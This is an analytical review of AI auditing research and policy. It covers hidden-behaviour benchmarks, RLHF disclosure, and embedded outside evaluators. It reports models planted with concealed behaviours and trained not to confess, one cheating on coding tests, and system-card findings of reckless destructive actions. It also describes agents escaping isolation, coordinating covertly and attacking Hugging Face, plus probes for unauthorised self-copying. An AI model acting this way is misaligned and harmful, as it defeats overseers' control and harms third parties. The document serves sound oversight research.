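Contests between people are hard to repeat because the auditors remember the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used four training recipes for each behaviour and trained every version not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

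| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of the model's answer | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

A second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the three best tools. Without this help, they did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools helped mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had relatively weak training against confessing, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with stronger training against confessing, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

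Some of the failures came from how the agent used its tools. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The autoencoder was useful at other times. When a model was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder, and 15 with the best black-box tools.

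A more capable auditor might get more from white-box tools than Haiku did. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that people can use such tools to uncover hidden objectives, but that AI agents struggle to combine many noisy readings into one explanation, and automated black-box attacks often do better. The results with Haiku also don't justify giving auditors minimal access. An auditor with only a chat window could not have used any of the three best black-box tools, because they require control over the format of the input or the beginning of the answer.

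In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked whether white-box tools reveal anything that better questions could not. They trained 720 versions of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some versions learned to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict the model's other decisions.

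When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a circuit-tracing method gave no reliable benefit. The researchers found that these other methods mostly reflected which fact the model was processing and that fact's value, while gradients tracked which facts affected the decision. An accurate reading can therefore be of little use to an auditor, as with a successful probe for a user's politics.

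They also prove an upper limit on what a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here, I is the information the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor could learn from the model's earlier decisions and explanations. If I is zero, an ideal auditor gains nothing from the tool. If I is 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits), the gain is at most 5 points.

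In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), white-box tools were better at uncovering a model's secret than ordinary questions but worse than black-box attacks. When the auditor asked directly for the secret, the model could refuse without activating it, so there was often nothing to read. Even with white-box tools, auditors may therefore need prompts that make the model use the secret while they are looking.

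What the audit is looking for also matters. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested medical models with planted biases. All three of its white-box tools helped auditors find racial bias, but steering made them worse at finding age bias. Black-box methods have clear failures too, such as the one in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). But to show that reading activations would have worked where a black-box method failed, somebody has to try both on the same model.

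The cleanest comparison would keep the auditor and the flaws the same and change only the access. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) comes close. It used GPT-6 Astra to audit medical prediction models, some of which contained planted flaws. But it gave Astra the weights of only two models, neither with planted flaws, so that part of the study can measure false alarms but not whether the weights help an auditor find a flaw.

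### Planted and natural faults

In all these comparisons, researchers planted the faults, often through brief extra training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour that had arisen naturally. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a line of computer code in 26 of 30 answers. The code had parameters named "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the maximum. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 answers, so the names had evidently caused it.

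The researchers collected many such experiments and turned each into a prediction task, in which Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, a model that describes activations in words, or a model that answers questions about them. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after an overnight automated search for better ways to use each tool. Some of the researchers had helped to develop two of the tools, so they probably did not want those tools to fail.

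Karvonen and colleagues think that planted faults make such tools look better than they are. A short burst of training leaves traces in the activations, which an auditor can find by looking for concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural fault is usually in the prompt itself, so it doesn't stand out. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected the two. For the tool that describes activations in words, an AI judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where there was a real effect.

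Defenders of interpretability tools often say the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which auditors can then test in other ways. The researchers looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested an explanation. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data had paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone.

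The negative result is limited to predictors that could read activations but not change them, because an intervention would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The test also covers only behaviour that a change to the prompt can explain, and an auditor hardly needs white-box access for that. Auditors most need to look inside a model when no prompt can settle the question, such as whether the model behaved well only because it classified the situation as a likely test. The tools may work better in those cases, but their errors are also hardest to detect there.

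### What the access paper concedes

Casper and colleagues had admitted some of these weaknesses in 2024. In their main text, they called methods for finding concepts in activations imperfect and described thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge. In an appendix, they wrote that research on white-box tools often struggles to keep up with the size and abilities of leading AI systems, and that nobody can yet explain in detail how such a system works inside. Few interpretability benchmarks involved practical tasks, and researchers commonly judged their methods by intuition. In a second appendix, they concluded that audits will be limited in the risks they can identify until the tools improve.

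The paper uses these gaps to argue for more access. It says that the most informative way to evaluate a tool is to try it on real systems, which for leading models takes partnerships between researchers and developers. That is a reasonable case for giving researchers access, but it is different from the claim that auditors can already get stronger assurances by looking inside a model. Practical benchmarks existed by 2026, which meets one of the complaints. The benchmark results give only patchy support to the claim about stronger assurances, and the most consistent gains came from gradients rather than from the concept-finding tools that the paper suggested might reveal what a model knows.

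### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers with full access to their own models already publish evidence of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive as it takes them. An auditor who saw only the actions could not easily tell whether the model knew this.

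For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*. It then used gradients to identify the features that had affected the output, which had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic also looked for unspoken signs that the model recognised a test, then suppressed them to see whether its behaviour changed. This intervention comes closer to establishing a cause than a probe or a feature label can.

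The card for Mythos 5.2 uses a scoring system described by cheema. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge rates the evidence for a given internal state from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak, or that the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more requires a link to a concrete choice. The scale rightly separates what a model represents from what it uses, but a judge who infers a link has not tested it. If the tools' outputs include causes as rarely as Karvonen and colleagues found, the judge must infer most of the links. Karvonen and colleagues add that most examples of internal evidence in the cards for Mythos 5 and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 are hedged, because there is no known right answer to check them against.

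## Records of training and deployment

An auditor with all of a model's weights may still not know who rated its training examples, which tests it failed during development, or whether anyone monitors what the model does inside the company. The developer's records contain that information, and both MIT-led papers recommend that developers share it. The RLHF paper lists what companies should disclose, and the audit paper explains how auditors could use it.

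### The RLHF paper's disclosure list

Casper and colleagues want companies that use RLHF in high-stakes systems to disclose 11 kinds of detail, each of which could point to a risk.

| Stage | What to disclose | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Pretraining process and data | Biases that the model had before any feedback |
| Feedback | Selection and training of raters | Malicious, unrepresentative or unqualified raters |
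| Feedback | Selection of the examples to rate | Unrepresentative examples; poisoned data, if they come from a public product |
| Feedback | Type of feedback, such as choices or scores | Feedback that leaves out too much |
| Feedback | Quality checks and agreement between raters | Careless rating |
| Reward model | Loss function (the formula for fitting it) and treatment of disagreement | A poor match with how people judge |
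| Reward model | Test results, including attempts to make it fail | Errors that training could exploit |
| Trained model | Test results, including for risky abilities such as deception | Bad behaviour that training produced or missed |
| Wider safety | Results of internal and external audits | Known problems |
| Wider safety | Expected risks and likely failures | Risks the company has overlooked |
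| Wider safety | Plans to monitor the model and correct failures | Gaps in protection after release |

There is a clear case for disclosing how a company chose its raters, because outsiders know about past choices only from the companies' own papers. Anthropic, for example, reported that 82% of its initial pool of raters were white, as were 68% of those it hired. From the hiring figure alone, an auditor could not tell whether Anthropic's selection had caused the imbalance. The pool figure shows that the imbalance existed before selection and was larger then.

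The entry on disagreement addresses the danger that a reward model will treat a minority's preferences as noise. Suppose raters split 60–40 between answers A and B. Every rater may be unsure and pick A 60% of the time, or 60% of raters may always pick A and the rest always pick B. The usual fit gives A the same lead in both cases. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish them either, because two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time in both. Asking the same people twice would distinguish them, since unsure raters would repeat their choice 52% of the time and firm raters every time. An auditor looking for a suppressed minority therefore needs the individual ratings, which the list does not include.

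A record of where feedback came from might have helped an auditor detect the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update of spring 2025. An auditor who knew before the release that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' ratings would have had good reason to test for it.

Test results for a reward model are less useful if they give only a single accuracy figure. Wang and colleagues' two reward models had the same accuracy, but training with them had very different effects. Casper and colleagues also ask for red teaming, in which testers try to make the reward model fail, and this would have been more likely to reveal the difference.

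### What auditors can do with the records

Casper and colleagues argue in the audit paper that such outside-the-box access helps auditors design tests, gives them clues about likely problems and lets them trace a fault to its source.

Developers may have spent weeks or months refining the code and settings used to fine-tune a large model, and an auditor who can use them does not have to repeat that work. Auditors can also find mistakes in the code that are hard to see in a model's outputs, such as the shortened passages in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment.

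Auditors who know what the company has already tested can focus on what remains untested. If the company says it has fixed a problem, auditors can judge the fix better when they have the data used to make it and the model's weights from before and after.

To support access to training data, the paper mainly cites two dataset audits. Abeba Birhane and colleagues in 2021, and later David Thiel, found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets. They could do this because the datasets were public. With a private dataset, outsiders depend on the company's own checks. Auditors may also need the data to look for poisoning, judge whether a company has used copyrighted work lawfully, or find out whether the training data included test questions, which would inflate the model's scores.

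Auditors sometimes need documentation of how developers made the training data, as well as the data itself. The answers in OLMo 3's preference data caused sycophancy, but almost nothing in them pointed to it, so an auditor would have needed the documentation too.

Records also show whether a developer behaved responsibly, for instance in how it responded to a bad test result. Casper and colleagues add that developers who have to show auditors their methods may take fewer risks. This is plausible, but one of the two works they cite for it is the RLHF paper, which suggests that transparency could improve incentives but doesn't measure the effect.

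Finally, auditors may need technical help. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, audited Anthropic's models. Anthropic wrote afterwards that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach, so the audit may have underestimated what the models could do. Getting a model to perform near its limits is difficult, and most of the people who know how to do it work for AI companies.

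However, closer collaboration could let a developer learn exactly how an audit works and prepare its model to pass. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors make specific requests for help and that developers answer them in good faith, but they do not work out how a law could require this without giving developers influence over the audit.

### Telling the public and telling auditors

Under the RLHF paper's proposal, companies could disclose details to the public, to auditors or to both. Unlike private disclosure, public disclosure lets any researcher check the details and track progress on RLHF's known problems. The objections are that competitors could copy a company's methods and that others could use them to build dangerous systems.

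Casper and colleagues reply that a company can often describe its safety measures without giving away anything others could implement, and can show auditors the rest in private. A competitor would gain little from learning how often raters agreed or where they lived, so it makes sense to publish those details. But a competitor could train its own reward model on the full set of ratings, so it makes sense to let auditors inspect those in private instead.

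Companies have another motive for secrecy, according to the audit paper, because their records may show poor performance or careless risk management, damage their reputation and expose them to lawsuits. This explains why voluntary disclosure tends to be limited, but it is hardly a reason to keep the records from auditors.

Apollo Research proposes that outsiders review sensitive material and report only their conclusion. This protects the company's secrets, but readers have to trust the auditor's judgement and trust the company to hand over everything relevant. Casper and colleagues warn that companies can disclose information selectively and may favour auditors who reach flattering conclusions. If the evidence has to stay private, the auditors can at least state publicly which material they were allowed to see.

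### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest measure of public disclosure, scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.7, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 36. Training data was one of the topics companies were most secretive about, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

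The fall from 58 to 40.7 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour to an unknown degree, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added new companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* mentions the change of criteria but notes that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

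The Index covers only part of the RLHF paper's list. It covers a company's five largest sources of new human-generated data, the instructions for producing that data, and the workers' pay, location and protections. It also covers the stages of training and the objective of each. But by their published definitions, none of the 100 indicators requires a company to disclose how it chose its raters, how often they agreed or how it tested its reward model, so a company could get a perfect score while leaving out some of the details that matter most for RLHF.

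According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for transparency about data, computing power and other inputs to training. This somewhat weakens the objection about trade secrets, since it shows that companies can disclose such information and still run an AI business. However, those four companies do not make the most capable models, so they may have less to lose from disclosure.

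Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Anyone can run white-box tests on these models because their weights are public, but auditors still have to ask the developers how the models were trained.

The Index is also dated, because it scored models such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced. Documents about newer models contain some unusually frank accounts of training. Google describes the accidental penalty on written reasoning, and Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.8 speculating about graders. Outsiders could not have learned this by querying the finished models. But the companies chose which episodes to describe, and readers cannot tell how many they left out.

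### Auditing the company as well as the model

The 2024 audit paper treated records mainly as a way to understand a model. More recent proposals call for auditing the company's conduct. One reason is that companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues predicted that the most advanced future systems would first operate inside the companies that build them. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research and a co-author of the audit paper, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

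A company's controls partly determine what a model can do inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 examined these controls at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, METR wanted to know what newly trained models could get away with before anyone outside knew they existed. In one part of the study, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways an evil version of Claude could start an unauthorised copy of itself without getting caught. Such a test could find a weakness in the company's defences even if no current model would exploit it.

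Training can come under review in a similar way. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, which Apollo Research also published, describes three levels of access:

- In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test unfinished versions of the model without seeing the training data.
- In data inspections, they examine the example conversations, the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, and records of what the model did during training.
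- In process reviews, the developer documents its decisions and shares them.

Data inspections update the RLHF paper's list, since programs and AI judges now supply much of the reward that once came from human raters. The proposal acknowledges that companies have little reason to grant deep access until outsiders have reliable methods for assessing a training run, and that outsiders can hardly develop those methods without access. It recommends starting with shallow access and deepening it over time.

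Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the systems that align or control it. The table's right-hand column gives the evidence an outsider would need for each claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, graders and records of behaviour during training |
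| Strong tests find no tendency towards it | The model, and details of the tests |
| The model never attempted it inside the company | Logs of internal use, and the share of that use that monitors cover |
| Someone would notice if the model reasoned about it | The monitors, and evidence that the model's reasoning is readable |

Tests of the finished model mainly address the second claim. How well a clean record supports the third depends on how much the record covers. If a company runs a million internal sessions and monitors 900,000 of them, finding no incidents is weak evidence about the other 100,000, especially if those are experiments with the safeguards switched off.

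Examining a company's process cannot replace testing its models. As Cen and Alur pointed out, the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. A company may also have excellent written procedures that its staff ignore, a form of what the audit paper calls cosmetic compliance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. Outsiders want access to the records to gain some of that knowledge.

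### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face became the main example in this debate. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model, and had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages through an internal system for storing software. Some then used a previously unknown flaw in that system to reach the internet, and about 700 took part in the attack.

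Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is clearly right about the timing, since the research model did much of the hacking and a test of a product just before its release would not have involved that model. But Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, because it was already taking steps to become the kind of evaluator it recommends. It also cites the audit paper in support, although that paper is more about what auditors can see than when they start.

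It is harder to say whether better access would have prevented the attack. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. The warning was in the company's records, but employees with access to them did not stop what followed, and an outsider might also have missed it.

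OpenAI's own report provides a better argument for auditing the company. It states that the safeguards OpenAI uses for its products would have detected the incident. If so, OpenAI had safeguards that worked but did not use them where it ran these tests. An auditor could have found that gap by asking which systems the safeguards covered, without predicting what the agents would do.

The investigation afterwards allows a rare comparison between public information and what researchers learned inside OpenAI. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, had followed the public reports beforehand, but she writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that her idea of what had happened was fundamentally wrong. She had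 assumed that a few agents escaped separately, or that one had started several others. Some of the missing facts became public soon afterwards, when OpenAI gave a conference talk and published its report. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning, while METR's report does quote it.

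METR's report also states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers therefore learn something about the limits of the evidence without learning what OpenAI kept private. Still, three people had only six days to study an attack that was already over, and Jackson and Ford call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Longer access began to follow that autumn. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, examining training and internal use as well as the models.

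## Giving access without leaking the model

The main objection to deeper access is that more people could leak or steal what a developer wants to protect. Casper and colleagues accept that a leak could expose a company's trade secrets and let others misuse the model, but they argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk to about the level that companies already accept from common practices. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, which tested these safeguards in practice.

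### Weights, trade secrets and dangerous knowledge

Limits on data transfer protect a model's weights well because the weights take up so much space. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. If an auditor can transfer out only 1 gigabyte of results a day, copying the model would take 2,000 days. But these limits do almost nothing to protect information that is short. An unusual way of preparing training data may fit in a sentence that an auditor can remember, and instructions for making a pathogen, which a model without its usual safeguards might give a tester, may fit on a page.

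Auditors also add to an existing risk of leaks. Suppose 500 employees have access to the weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then 39.4%. Adding six equally careful evaluators would raise it to 39.7%. Casper and colleagues think employees may pose a greater risk than auditors of leaking know-how, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. However, an evaluator may work for several competitors at once. METR now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could unintentionally carry an idea from one to the other.

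Outside testing can also cause accidents. OpenAI describes a hacking exercise in which its models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. A fictional target's name happened to match a real web address. A model broke into the real site and used credentials it found there, according to the security-testing firm Irregular. Such accidents can happen even if the weights never leave the developer's servers.

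### Research interfaces

The safeguard that requires the least trust is an interface through which auditors send instructions to a model on the developer's computers. Ordinary interfaces only answer prompts, but a research interface would also let auditors compute a gradient, replace some activations or fine-tune a copy of the model. If it accepted every instruction of this kind, auditors would have de facto white-box access.

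Suppose an auditor wants to train a probe on 10,000 answers, each 1,000 word pieces long, using a layer with 10,000 activations per word piece. The raw activations would fill 200 gigabytes, which would take 200 days to export under the allowance of 1 gigabyte a day. If the auditor's code can train the probe on the developer's servers, only the finished probe has to be exported, and it takes up about 20 kilobytes. Auditors can therefore do white-box analysis under tight data limits, as long as they can run their own code on those servers.

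Casper and colleagues draw here on *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a 2023 study of what access researchers need, by Robert Trager and Benjamin Bucknall, who also co-wrote the audit paper. "Structured access" means letting people use a model under controlled conditions instead of giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues cite the study when they say that many evaluation methods need access to weights, activations, gradients or fine-tuning, and that designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once is an open research problem.

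Their example of an existing interface was OpenAI's service for fine-tuning GPT-3.5, but OpenAI is now phasing out self-service fine-tuning. Tools for open models allow deeper access. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research project led by David Bau, another co-author of the audit paper, lets researchers read and change the activations of large models on shared computers. It shows that remote white-box research is practical, but it provides little evidence about security, because anyone can already download the weights of those models.

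Progress was slower for closed models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what outside testers received for GPT-5 and similar models: early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, selected internal test results and, for several organisations, the model's raw reasoning. That is more than the query-only access of early 2024, but the list does not mention gradients or activations.

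OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method when a test was too expensive for them to repeat. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it spent several weeks sharing details of its fine-tuning tests with outside reviewers, and changed the final tests in response. Such a review exposes much less than direct access, but the reviewers depend on the developer to run the experiments honestly and report all the results.

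### Tests written on a mock model

Under another proposal, which Casper and colleagues call a flexible query API, auditors design their tests without access to the real model. The developer gives them a mock model and mock data that they can examine completely. They use these to write their tests, then submit the code for the developer to run on the real model and data.

This works well for a test that can run without supervision, such as a gradient-guided search for harmful prompts, which adjusts itself to whatever model it runs on. It works badly when the auditor has to interpret a result. Suppose an auditor finds that a probe for deception works best on layer 20 of the mock model. The real model may have three times as many layers and represent deception somewhere else, or in a form the probe can't detect. The auditor would learn this only when the results came back, and would then have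 to submit a new test.

The developer also sees every test before it runs, because it needs to check the code for attempts to copy the weights. This means it can prepare its model for the tests. A partial solution is to have the developer lock the model version before it receives the code. That protects the current audit, but not the next one if the auditor reuses the tests.

### Why withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient

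Casper and colleagues say that letting auditors see everything except the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing someone from rebuilding the model. It is not necessary because a few weights are useless on their own. An auditor who saw 1,000 weights out of a trillion would have a billionth of the model.

To see why it isn't sufficient, consider one step inside a neural network, which multiplies a list of activations x by a table of weights W:

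y = Wx

Each entry in y is a sum of products, each a weight times an activation. If an interface reported those products separately, the weights would be easy to recover. In the paper's example, a product is 0.6 and its activation is 2, so the weight is 0.3.

Reporting only x and y can be enough too. Suppose both lists have 10,000 entries, so W holds 100 million weights. An auditor who records x and y for 10,000 sufficiently different inputs can put the recorded lists side by side in two square tables, X and Y, and solve

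W = YX⁻¹

Rounding would make the rebuilt weights slightly inexact. The recordings take up about 400 megabytes, well within a daily allowance of 1 gigabyte. An auditor could repeat this for other parts of the network, although rebuilding a trillion weights this way would take 4 terabytes of recordings and, at that rate, about 11 years. An interface therefore has to limit both the amount and the kind of information it releases.

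Even the probabilities of output words can reveal part of a model. In March 2024, two months after the audit paper appeared, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini essentially recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using the company's public interface and no access to the weights.

A simple list of permitted data won't solve this problem, because the same activations that an auditor needs for a probe could help a thief rebuild a layer. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate, but they don't say who. If the developer decides alone, it can cite security to refuse an awkward request, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the reason is genuine.

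### Secure rooms and nuclear inspectors

Auditors can instead visit the developer and work with the full model in a secure room, on machines they cannot take away. The audit paper's main precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear facilities on site. On-site access costs more than access through an interface because people have to travel. But auditors can change their plans as they learn more, and Casper and colleagues think working on site leaves less risk that someone will leak or rebuild the model.

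The precedent shows that sensitive industries can operate under inspection, but it is less helpful for judging whether AI evaluators would be independent. IAEA inspectors work for an agency that governments fund, under agreements that oblige states to let them in. States can object to individual inspectors, so it is not unusual for a company to screen its evaluators. But an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily also decides what they may examine and whether to invite them back.

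Companies already use non-disclosure agreements to stop employees from leaking, and could ask auditors to sign them too. But an employee who leaks may lose their job and their career in the industry. Casper and colleagues write that it is unclear whether companies could give auditors equally strong reasons to comply without outside legal backing.

### Contracts and the rules of financial audit

Financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts, and Casper and colleagues describe how that industry limits the risk. Auditors are trained in confidentiality and sign contracts that penalise breaches. Each engagement has written terms suited to the client. In the United States, auditors must also follow the standards of a public oversight board and avoid conflicts of interest under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Securities and Exchange Commission helps enforce the rules.

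AI evaluation could adopt the contracts immediately, but it had no oversight board. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI said much the same two months later. Until standards exist, these terms are set only by private contract, and the company has more bargaining power because it controls the access.

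A contract that prevents leaks can also give the company control over the findings. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The testers needed written approval before publishing their research, and confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such reviews. But a company that can correct factual errors can also contest conclusions it dislikes, since the two sides may disagree about the facts.

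Financial audits have failed too. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from the company. The rules that Casper and colleagues want to borrow exist largely because confidentiality agreements and professional reputation had not been enough to prevent such failures.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

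Casper and colleagues warn that even when auditors have full access, the incentives of developers and auditors may not match the public interest without careful institutional design. They think a weak audit can be worse than none because it may give regulators and the public false confidence.

Payment is the most obvious problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline. A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to report a favorable result, but an assessor that wants to be invited again still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. This is also true of assessors that refuse the fee, if their work depends on access.

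Who chooses the auditor can matter more than who pays. Suppose five auditors each have an 80% chance of noticing that a model is unsafe. If a regulator picks one at random, the model passes 20% of the time. If the company can hire all five privately and publish the report it prefers, the model passes unless all five notice the problem. All five notice 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the company gets a clean report 67% of the time, even though the auditors are just as competent and honest as before. Requiring the company to disclose every audit it commissions would remove most of this advantage.

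In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that the evaluators it uses have expertise in testing advanced models, including how such tests go wrong, and that they be independent, for example by holding no equity in the company. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture shows how hard it may be to apply them. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That could pay for far more testing than small non-profits can manage. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology. Anthropic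 presents Accenture's experience deploying AI as an advantage, and concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

### The September pledges and the open letter

On 12 September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amodei's essay promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day and spoke of "employee-like access".

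"Employee-like access" does not correspond to any level in the audit paper. An engineer who trains models may have full white-box access, while an employee in the legal department may never see an activation. Most employees do have a great deal of outside-the-box access, since they can read internal messages, ask colleagues questions and notice when people are worried. A promise of employee-like access is therefore fairly ambitious in the outside-the-box access it offers, but it doesn't specify how much access it gives to the model itself.

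Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, published an open letter with conditions. Its members include METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. Dozens of people signed, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asked for:

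- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
- direct contact with the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results, and protection from retaliation
- several evaluators with different specialities at each company

Comparing evaluators with internal assessors is more precise than comparing them with employees in general. Most of the other conditions concern power rather than information, and the 2024 paper's three safeguards do not provide them. Groups such as METR stood to gain because they were likely to get the work, but the conditions would also make it harder for a company to choose a compliant evaluator.

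OpenAI soon published terms of its own. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. That reason is weaker when a finding concerns the company's conduct, such as a test it skipped.

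At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. It proposed that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute each one. Each claim determines what evidence the evaluator needs, so one can judge whether the access is sufficient.

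### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. They also received company computers and office space.

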